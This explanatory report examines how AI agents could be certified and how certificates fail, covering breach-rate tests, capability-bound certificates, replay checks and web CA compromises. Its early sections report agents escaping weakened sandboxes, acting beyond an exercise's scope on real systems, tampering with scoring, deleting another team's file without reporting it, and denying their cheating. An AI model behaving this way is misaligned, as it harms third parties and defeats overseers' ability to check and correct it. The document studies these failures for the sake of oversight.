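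Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate hacking exercise at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

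Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent tasked with freeing up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

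| Test | What counted as a breach | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Hacking exercise with internet access | Acting beyond the exercise's scope | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% |
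| Ordinary tasks, 25 scenarios | Cheating | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Ordinary tasks, 25 scenarios | Cheating | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Ordinary tasks, 25 scenarios | Cheating | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Ordinary tasks, 25 scenarios | Cheating | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The three Gemini models come from the same company, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave. The rates from different tests aren't comparable, because the tests counted different things under different conditions.

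Rates like these fit poorly into a certificate that an agent either has or lacks. The issuer has to decide how high a rate is acceptable, and a relying party sees only that the agent passed. Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.8% of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 tasks is:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A seller might accept that risk on €40 parts but not on €4 million machines. If the certificate included the rate and the test conditions, each seller could decide. However, a rate measured on file-management tasks may not predict how an agent handles payments.

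Tuan and Sanyal's proposed Trust Certificate has three possible verdicts: approved, conditional and rejected. Agents with more autonomy face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. An approved agent can still fail some of the time, and Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that simulations provide statistical evidence, not guarantees.

The rate also depends on how clearly the agent's instructions define the limit. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess in a test of "your ability", and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition that restricted "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts can't rule out occasional breaches, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Similarly, if an agent must seek approval for "consequential"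 actions, a tester may record a breach when the agent only interpreted the word differently.

Clear instructions don't always keep an agent within its limits. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Some prompts made four of the models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure, so a tester who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

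Testers can miss breaches in other ways too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead uses tasks with planted shortcuts that software can detect. Testers can't rely on asking the agent either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks and all five cheated, but most didn't admit it when asked. The payment rule is comparatively easy to check, because a tester can compare the bank's records with the log of approvals. It would be harder to judge whether a level 3 agent consulted its user about the right things.

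### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

METR, one of the possible issuers that Feng and colleagues name, has assessed a much broader claim about AI behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low. It claimed, among other things, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic listed as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

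In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

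METR's reasoning resembles the reasoning behind the invented level 3 rating, where the purchasing agent scored low because it lacked skill. Limited ability can be a good reason to expect little harm, but it isn't evidence that an agent will hold back when it can act.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

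METR had much more access in a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore couldn't check the conclusions, even though the assessor had more access. The seller's agent would likewise be unable to check the conclusions behind an autonomy certificate based on private tests.

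Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The purchasing agent's rule avoids some of this difficulty because it is narrow enough that one unapproved payment would disprove it. No single event would settle whether Anthropic's overall risk was low.

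### Limits that the surrounding software enforces

A developer can avoid many of these problems by enforcing the limit outside the model. Suppose the bank pays only when it receives an approval code that the purchasing agent's model can't produce or obtain. It then matters much less whether the model recognises a test or has seen another agent cheat. A tester can inspect the payment system, try to send payments without a code and confirm that the bank refuses them. A few hundred varied attempts would be better evidence than the same number of trial purchases, because simple software responds far more predictably than a model.

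AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of its exercise, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause lasted until AISI had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design.

Enforcement can fail as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026, which Anthropic found only after coming across overlooked transcripts in August. A tester who read the plan for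 the test environment but did not check the live connection could have unknowingly signed a false statement.

Software can also only enforce a limit on actions it recognises. The harness can hold every request to the purchasing agent's payment tool for approval, but it may let through an email in which the agent accepts a supplier's terms, committing the company to pay later. A tester could therefore vouch for "no bank payment leaves without a person's approval" with more confidence than for "level 4", which requires the agent to recognise every consequential action.

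## What happens to the attestation when the agent changes?

An attestation's signature stays valid when the agent changes, because the signature covers only the attestation's text. A relying party can detect the change only if the attestation describes the agent's parts and someone compares that description with the current agent.

### What can change after signing

Any of the changes below could make the purchasing agent start paying without approval.

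| Part of the agent | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider puts a newer model behind the same name |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The developer shortens it and loses the sentence about asking before paying |
| Tools | The company adds a second way to pay |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that the buyer "always approves" a certain supplier |
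| Environment | The company moves the agent to a browser that holds a saved card |
| Sub-agents | The agent starts passing orders to another agent, which has its own tools |

The agent's developer may not know about every change. Many companies rent a model from a provider and reach it over the internet at an address called an endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint can look healthy on measures such as speed and uptime while the provider changes the model's weights, numerical precision or hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of those changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy.

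An ordinary certificate, like the ones websites use, stays valid when the agent changes. A program that checks it looks at the signatures, the dates and whether the issuer has revoked it. Adding a payment tool affects none of these, and the agent can still prove that it holds the private key. Tying the certificate to the agent's code would catch more changes, but Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent can pick up new tools as it runs while its code stays the same.

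### How often agents change

Coding agents change often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harnesses of five open-source coding agents over the year to February 2026. Four averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, and most agents of this kind update themselves or prompt users to update. The study also ran 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% with no clear trend, though some of that variation is probably chance because 50 tasks is a small sample. The latest releases used over 70% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task than the first nine, which shows that a harness update can change how an agent works even when the model stays the same. The tasks didn't measure whether the agent consulted its user.

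In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Only 29% of updates from one release to the next changed the model's instructions or tool definitions. Some of those changes affect autonomy directly, such as one meant to stop Google's Gemini CLI from making changes when the user had only asked a question. Others are short-lived, as when one release of Anthropic's Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for looking them up, and the next release restored them a day later. A certificate tied to the exact list of tools would not have matched the agent for that day.

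Agents built for one business task may change less often than coding agents. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) traces the history of Zara, an agent that conducts tens of thousands of job interviews a week. Between late March and the end of August 2026, three updates that affected its behaviour reached the live version, and two of them brought in a new voice model. How often a company's purchasing agent changes may be closer to Zara's pace than to a coding agent's.

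An agent's tools can change independently of the agent. Agents often use outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Among the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so at least once without changing any identifier. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

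Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about three-quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. The two studies roughly agree, because the changed servers in Kraishan's census make up 21% of the whole registry. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed. If an agent used ten servers that changed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one change in a month would be:

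1 − 0.881¹⁰ ≈ 72%

Both studies could miss changes that matter to an attestation, because the registry doesn't record the definitions of the tools themselves.

### A certificate tied to the agent's tools

Zhou uses the term "silent capability escalation" for cases where an agent gains or modifies a tool and its credentials remain valid. The proposed remedy, from March 2026, is a capability-bound certificate, which extends the X.509 format with a description of the agent:

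| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Identifiers of the agent and of its parent, the person, organisation or agent above it |
| Public key | The key that matches the agent's private key |
| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Skills manifest | For each tool, an identifier, a version, a hash and its permissions |
| Trust constraints | The most sensitive credentials the agent may use, how far it may delegate, which models it may run, and a rate limit |
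| Reproducibility commitment | How closely a rerun of the model should match its original output: fully, statistically or with no promise |
| Validity | Start and end dates |
| Signature | The issuer's signature on all of the above |

The parent field arranges certificates in a tree, with people and organisations above agents. A sub-agent's constraints can't be looser than its parent's, and its permitted depth of delegation must be smaller. The purchasing agent therefore couldn't give a sub-agent access to more sensitive credentials than its own.

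The certificate has no field for an autonomy level or for a rule such as "a person approves each payment". The nearest equivalent is a sensitivity rating for credentials, and only humans can use those in the most sensitive tier. If the company put its bank login in that tier, the purchasing agent couldn't use it.

The skills manifest links the document to the agent's current state. At signing, the issuer puts the list of tools into canonical form, *C*, and hashes it with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Later, a program does the same with the tools the agent has at time *t*:

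*H*(cert) = SHA-256(*C*(tools at signing))

*H*(*t*) = SHA-256(*C*(tools at time *t*))

Access allowed only if *H*(*t*) = *H*(cert)

When an agent asks to use a credential, the verifier goes through four phases and refuses at the first failure:

1. **Chain integrity.** It checks that the chain starts at a trusted root, that every signature is valid, and that no certificate has looser constraints than the one above it.
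2. **Capability binding.** It hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. **Trust constraints.** It checks that the credential isn't more sensitive than the agent may use.
4. **Revocation.** It checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

In Zhou's example, an issuer certifies a coding agent with two tools, one for generating code and one for running unit tests. The agent later gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's name, key and expiry date are unchanged, so an ordinary certificate would pass. Under Zhou's scheme, the agent passes the first phase because the chain of signatures is intact. In the second phase, the verifier hashes a list of three tools, gets a different result and denies access. The agent must give up the browser or get a new certificate that includes it.

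Zhou built a prototype and tested it on five agents making real calls to Claude models. It detected all seven staged attacks, including one that added a tool, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. The checks took about 10 milliseconds of a roughly one-minute run. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so the results show that the mechanism works as built but are weaker evidence that it would detect an attacker who has studied it.

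### What the hash leaves out

The comparison covers only the moment when it is made. If the coding agent had a browser last week and someone has since removed it, the hashes match again, even though anything the agent saved from the web would still be in its memory. Zhou's formal statement of the rule would lock the agent out permanently after one mismatch, but the published procedure checks only the current list.

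The hash excludes memory by design. Zhou separates an agent's capabilities, which determine what it can do, from its context, which affects what it chooses to do. Context includes conversation history, memories, preferences and the user's instructions. The separation is practical because hashing context would invalidate the certificate after nearly every conversation. However, the purchasing agent's payment rule may depend on that context. A saved note that the buyer "always approves" a supplier could lead the agent to pay without asking, even though its tools haven't changed. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt, so the developer could delete "ask before paying" without affecting the hash.

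The manifest contains a hash of the source code for open-source tools, but for closed tools the issuer can hash only the public description, which consists of the name, version and accepted inputs. Zhou acknowledges that the provider can change the code behind that description. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives a real case in which two releases of DBHub, a database tool, had matching descriptions but behaved differently. The earlier release changed the database even in read-only mode, and the later one rejected the same request. Zhou's hash includes the version number, so it would change if the provider gave such an update a new number, but a provider can alter an online service without doing so.

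Some tools are so general that listing them reveals little about what an agent can do. An agent that can run any code may be able to fetch web pages without installing a browser. Zhou notes that the certificate correctly records such a tool but doesn't predict what code the agent will run with it.

The verifier also has to get the current list of tools from somewhere. Inside one company, software between the agent and its tools can supply it. A seller's agent can't observe the purchasing agent's tools this way, so it would depend on a list from the buyer's side. Because a buyer may not want to reveal that list, Zhou offers a variant in which the agent proves that its tools match the certificate without naming them all. This raises verification time from 0.1 to about 14 milliseconds. The agent also recomputes the hash itself, so the seller still relies on the agent's software to do this honestly.

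### Rerunning the model

The certificate names a model, but a provider could serve a different one under that name. To detect this, Zhou proposes a replay check. The verifier takes an input that the agent received, runs the declared model on it again with the same settings, and compares the outputs. The main measure, CharMatch, counts the positions at which both outputs have the same character:

CharMatch = matching positions ÷ length of the longer output

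The check passes if the result reaches a threshold *θ*. Passing *n* independent checks in a row puts an upper limit on the share of the agent's outputs that would fail, just as 200 trial purchases without a breach limited the breach rate. Let *ε* be that limit and *α* the chance that an agent at the limit would pass every check:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = *α*, so *ε* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

Zhou writes the result as *ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*) and uses *α* = 0.01, which gives 99% confidence. The more common *α* = 0.05 gives 95%.

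| Checks passed | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 25 | 11% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The formula assumes that the agent passed every check and that the inputs were an independent random sample of its real work. The verifier also needs access to the same version of the model and a genuine record of the input. Zhou requires senders to sign their messages so that an agent can't rewrite its own input, but this fails if the sender is dishonest too.

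Even when these assumptions hold, the limit covers only differences in output, not their consequences. After 100 passed checks, up to 3% of outputs could still differ. That is up to 30 in 1,000 orders, and those might be the most expensive. A single changed digit in an account number could also leave the match above 98%. If a false note in memory was part of the recorded input, the declared model may well repeat the original mistake and pass.

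The check also requires a model to give nearly the same answer twice. Zhou tested this with 100 prompts on nine models from seven providers, using the setting that should make outputs most predictable, and made 15,120 comparisons. Zhou reports 5,400 requests, but ten runs of every prompt on every model would take 9,000, and the study's description doesn't explain the difference. The table shows six of the nine models, all now well behind the best available.

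| Outputs compared | Average CharMatch |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with itself | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| Different models | 0.114 |

The most consistent model scored 5.8 times as high as the least consistent one. An honest rerun of Kimi K2.5 differs from the original almost as much as another model's output does, so replay provides little information about an agent built on that model.

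Zhou would set the threshold *θ* at 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The prose threshold is too low to be useful on its own, because the average match between different models is 0.114. Zhou describes that average as "well below" the threshold, but the study's own figures put it above. At 0.146, the best single threshold Zhou found for CharMatch, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions still add up to about 43%.

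The formula requires an unbroken run of passes, so false alarms undermine it. An honest agent that passes each check with 90% probability has only a 0.003% chance of passing 100 in a row. The small limits in the table are therefore realistic only for nearly deterministic models.

Replay did better at catching crude tampering. Zhou trained hidden behaviours into three small open models. Replay detected at least 90% of the altered versions in every configuration, because the training had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou warns that subtler methods may be harder to detect.

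If one agent in a chain of sub-agents makes no reproducibility commitment, nobody can confirm that its output came from the declared model. Replaying the next agent would show only that it processed its input correctly, and that input might be false.

An issuer could instead monitor an endpoint for changes. Leshin and colleagues' system sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compares the spread of answers over time, so it works even when a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper method that uses prompts whose answers shift after even tiny changes to the model. It was tried on 131 endpoints. With either method, the issuer could detect that the purchasing agent's model had changed, but would then have to test the agent again to learn whether it still asks before paying.

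### What hardware attestation adds

In remote attestation, a chip signs a measurement of the software, so there is no need to compare outputs. The agent or its model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor shielded from the rest of the machine. Swapping the model changes the measurement if the chip measures the model's weights. Zhou regards remote attestation as the strongest evidence that the declared model ran, but notes that most services offering models over the internet don't provide it.

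The measurement shows which code the machine loaded, but not what the agent will decide. The same model can ask for approval on one order and place the next without asking, depending on the supplier's email or a note in memory. The measurement also doesn't cover tools on another company's server. Zhou points out that an agent with valid hardware attestation can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing, so the check on the tool manifest is still necessary.

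Relying parties must also trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip on its way to the data centre. Researchers have found flaws in several generations of these chips, and an operator with physical access has more opportunities to interfere than a remote attacker. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce a false measurement that looks genuine.

### The cost of renewal

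Strict binding requires a new certificate for every change to a tool. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible because each takes under 100 microseconds. That estimate leaves out testing. If the issuer repeated 200 trial purchases for each new certificate, it would run 104,000 a year, or 10,400 if all ten updates arrived together each week. Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate has the same problem because it is tied to one version of an agent.

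Zhou suggests reducing the work by letting a certificate accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, or by making it short-lived and automatically renewed. Both weaken the protection, because a range lets in updates that nobody has examined, and automatic renewal conflicts with Zhou's requirement that a person or organisation explicitly reauthorise every change. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, is looser, requiring only that a tool's permissions fall within the agent's certified boundary. If the purchasing agent's boundary already included payments, a second payment tool could fit inside it.

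*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured this trade-off on real tools by comparing successive versions in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. A tool's schema lists the inputs it accepts, and an update can widen the schema without breaking old requests. For example, Desktop Commander, a tool for running commands on a computer, began letting the agent choose the command interpreter. Old requests still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter might not hold for another.

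The table shows how often users would have been asked to re-approve an existing tool under each rule. It also shows how many of the 412 updates that widened a schema without breaking old requests would have gone through without user approval.

| When the user must approve again | Approvals requested | Widened schemas accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
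| After any change to its schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Only if old requests might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| If the schema might accept something new | 645 | 0 |

The last rule, Ameur and colleagues' own, catches all 412 with 28 more questions than the loosest rule, so it looks like a good compromise. But it doesn't trigger a question when a tool's description is edited, and Paixão and colleagues found that descriptions can contain instructions to the model about when to use a tool. None of the four rules detects when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition doesn't. Ameur and colleagues also warn that 645 questions in 21 months would still invite rubber-stamping.

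Current software is looser than any of these rules. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products that connect agents to MCP tools or scan those tools for risks. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again when a tool's schema widened. Microsoft's VS Code, for instance, links an approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid when the schema changes.

The work of renewal also depends on how much the attestation claims. "Level 4" describes the whole agent, so a new model, prompt or tool could make it false. The narrower claim about bank payments is easier to keep current if the bank enforces it with an approval code. The company could then replace the model or add a supplier search without having that claim retested. The issuer would need to test it again only when someone changed how payments reach the bank or how people approve them.

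## Can an attestation be forged?

Attackers can obtain a false attestation that passes every check by getting hold of the issuer's key, misleading the issuer, or finding an issuer that signs carelessly. These methods are usually easier than breaking the signature. The web's certificate authorities (CAs) have failed in all three ways.

### Four routes to a false certificate

In each case below, the signature on the false certificate is mathematically correct, so a browser that checked only signatures would accept it.

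| Route | What goes wrong | Example from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Broken mathematics | An attacker produces a valid signature without the issuer's key | In 2008 researchers made a working CA certificate by exploiting a weak hash function |
| Exposed key | An attacker copies the issuer's key, works it out, or takes over the machine that uses it | DigiNotar in 2011, eMudhra in 2026 |
| Deceived issuer | The issuer follows its procedure, but the applicant fools it | In 2015 a Finnish man got a certificate for Microsoft's live.fi by registering an email address there that the CA took as proof of control |
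| Careless or dishonest issuer | The issuer skips its checks or breaks its own rules | In 2015 Symantec staff issued test certificates for google.com without Google's knowledge |

Most recorded incidents at certificate authorities (CAs) come from carelessness. Serrano, Hadan and Camp examined 379 of them in *A Complete Study of P.K.I.* (2019). Software bugs were the most common cause, followed by CAs misreading the rules or not knowing them. Many of these incidents were mistakes in a certificate's format that gave an attacker nothing useful.

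Deceiving a certificate authority (CA) is less common, but it requires no cryptographic skill. A CA checks that an applicant controls a domain, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the website. Anyone who seizes the domain can pass that check, which made the 2026 hijacks of country domains dangerous. Exposed CA keys are rarer still, but a single one is enough to endanger the whole web, because browsers generally accept any trusted CA's signature for any domain.

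Breaking the cryptography is the rarest way to forge an attestation. In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues described how they forged a certificate authority (CA) certificate by exploiting MD5, a hash function. The forgery was possible partly because some CAs still used MD5 four years after cryptographers had found different texts with the same MD5 digest.

### DigiNotar, 2011

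DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that served ordinary websites and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the security company Fox-IT's final report on its investigation of a break-in there.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the network that held its certificate authority (CA) servers, and produced the first false certificate on July 10. Fox-IT found 531 false certificates covering 53 names, including google.com. The true number may be higher, because the intruder had controlled all eight CA servers and tampered with their logs. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware designed to prevent copying, but the intruder could make the hardware sign certificates without copying the keys.

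On July 19 a routine check at DigiNotar found certificates with no matching records. The company revoked the ones it found and told neither the public nor the browser makers. It had missed one for google.com. In August someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google's services, and could have read people's Gmail. Browsers often checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and Fox-IT used the logs of those checks to estimate who was affected. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

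An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack in late August by posting a Chrome warning on Google's help forum. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of CAs that could sign for Google's sites. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate. DigiNotar revoked it on August 29, 50 days after the intruder made it, and browser makers began removing the company from their trust stores. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations in early September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

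### eMudhra, 2026

eMudhra, an Indian CA, exposed its keys without any break-in. In April 2025 it created eight intermediate certificates whose private keys it had generated with "near-zero entropy", meaning almost no randomness, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. A private key is secret only if outsiders can't predict it. Anyone who noticed the flaw could have signed certificates for any website, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public page about the incident, notes that the eight certificates led up to roots that Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Chrome all trusted.

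The flaw went unreported for about 18 months. On October 17, 2026, a researcher named Wayne reported it to the root programs, the teams at browser and operating system makers that decide which CAs their software trusts. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and Mozilla's notice *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (Jackson) give the times of the first responses.

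| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 18:05 UTC | Chrome's root program receives the report and blocks the keys the same day |
| October 17, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| October 17, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| October 19 | Apple blocks them; the makers of other software learn of the problem |
| October 20 | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla and Google publish their accounts |
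| November 16 | Last day on which a newly logged eMudhra certificate can still be trusted in Chrome |

Firefox users were protected less than three hours after Mozilla heard of the problem. Chrome and Firefox each have a list of revoked certificates that they can update without the user installing or restarting anything. Chrome blocked the public keys instead of individual certificates. This also blocked the certificates that another CA, Sectigo, had signed for the same keys, which would otherwise have given browsers a second chain to a trusted root.

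The main browsers were probably never at risk. They accept a website's certificate only if it comes with evidence of an entry in a public log, and the logs contained no entries for these intermediates from the period when the keys were exposed. Much other software doesn't require a log entry, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it.

eMudhra revoked the eight certificates, and eMudhra (2026) described the incident as involving "a specific set of intermediate CA certificates". Chrome's team was not convinced that the risk ended there. It had already removed one of eMudhra's two roots from its trust store. After asking how the company generated and handled its keys, and getting answers it considered inadequate, it also limited the second root to certificates logged by November 16. By then eMudhra had announced that it was leaving the business of issuing website certificates.

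### Software that the browsers' blocks didn't reach

Many non-browser programs that connect to websites don't use a browser's block list. They use a trust store that comes with the operating system, the programming language or an add-on package, and someone has to update each one. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists separate fixes for the command-line tool curl, the languages Go and Rust, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs), Python's certifi package and several versions of Linux. Fixes for the operating system FreeBSD and for Bun, which also runs JavaScript, were still pending when the page listed them.

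Jackson points out that these programs would have needed no update if they reliably checked for revocation and rejected any certificate whose status they couldn't confirm. Many don't check at all. To protect them, Mozilla removed the root above the eight intermediates from the trust store it shares with other software, although Firefox no longer needed the change. Removing a root also blocks legitimate websites that depend on it. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of the incident, links to two reports of Indian government sites that would not load.

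AI agents are mostly in the slower group. An agent that calls a supplier's server from a Python program probably relies on certifi, and one that fetches a page from the command line may use curl. A company may also run its agent from a fixed software image, which keeps the old trust store until someone rebuilds the image. In October 2026, Firefox could have protected a buyer from a forged certificate that the buyer's purchasing agent would still have accepted.

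A forged website certificate could also undermine an attestation whose issuer had done nothing wrong. If the seller's agent fetches the public key for an Agent Card from the address given in the card's signature, it relies on the website certificate of the server at that address. An attacker with a forged certificate who intercepted the connection could impersonate the server and supply a different key, and the agent would then accept a card that the attacker had signed. A seller that already holds the issuer's public key avoids this risk, just as Chrome detected the false google.com certificate because it already had a list of the CAs Google used.

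### How long a signature scheme can last

In December 2026 the makers of the main browsers lost confidence in one of the web's most common signature schemes. ECDSA is a method of signing based on elliptic curves, and P-256, which NIST standardised in 2000, is one of the curves it can use. The private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key *Q* is the result of adding a fixed point *G* on the curve to itself *d* times:

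*Q* = *dG*

Computing *Q* from *d* is quick. Recovering *d* from a properly generated *Q* takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, using the best general method in the published literature:

√(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ steps

Forging a signature on the P-256 curve without the private key would take about 2¹²⁸ operations with the best known conventional attack, which is far beyond any existing computer. The larger curve P-384 raises the figure to 2¹⁹², but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break both.

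On December 3, in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the Chrome security team announced a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256. The change is due on March 15, 2027, after which visitors to a website whose certificate chain contains such a key will see a full-page warning. The team cited "increased urgency" in moving the web to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

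The announcement followed a warning from three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name an algorithm, and *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Google drew no link between the discoveries and its decision. Mozilla went further, writing that well-funded states might be able to break at least one widely used public-key method. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice today, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (AsiaOne, 2026). The decision is therefore evidence of serious doubt about P-256,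 but nobody has published a break.

About a quarter of the website certificates that Chrome trusts depend on a P-256 CA key. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) counts 340 CA certificates with such keys, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program. The switch should still be manageable, because more than 99% of the affected website certificates expire before the deadline and most sites can change at an ordinary renewal. The rule doesn't yet apply to a website's own key.

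Google's CA has more certificates to move than any other. Its founder, Hurst, recalls that it chose P-256 because the smaller signatures made connections faster and the larger curve, P-384, seemed to offer no extra protection. Experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves together. That was reasonable if a quantum computer was the only threat, but P-384 may offer more protection against advances in attacking elliptic curves on ordinary computers. All nine of the Google CA's elliptic-curve intermediates were on P-256.

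P-256 had been a standard for more than 26 years, and certificate authorities got 102 days' notice. They had earlier hints, since the NSA had dropped the curve from its recommendations in 2015. Timetables can shorten suddenly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reported that in March 2026 Google was aiming to complete its own move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029.

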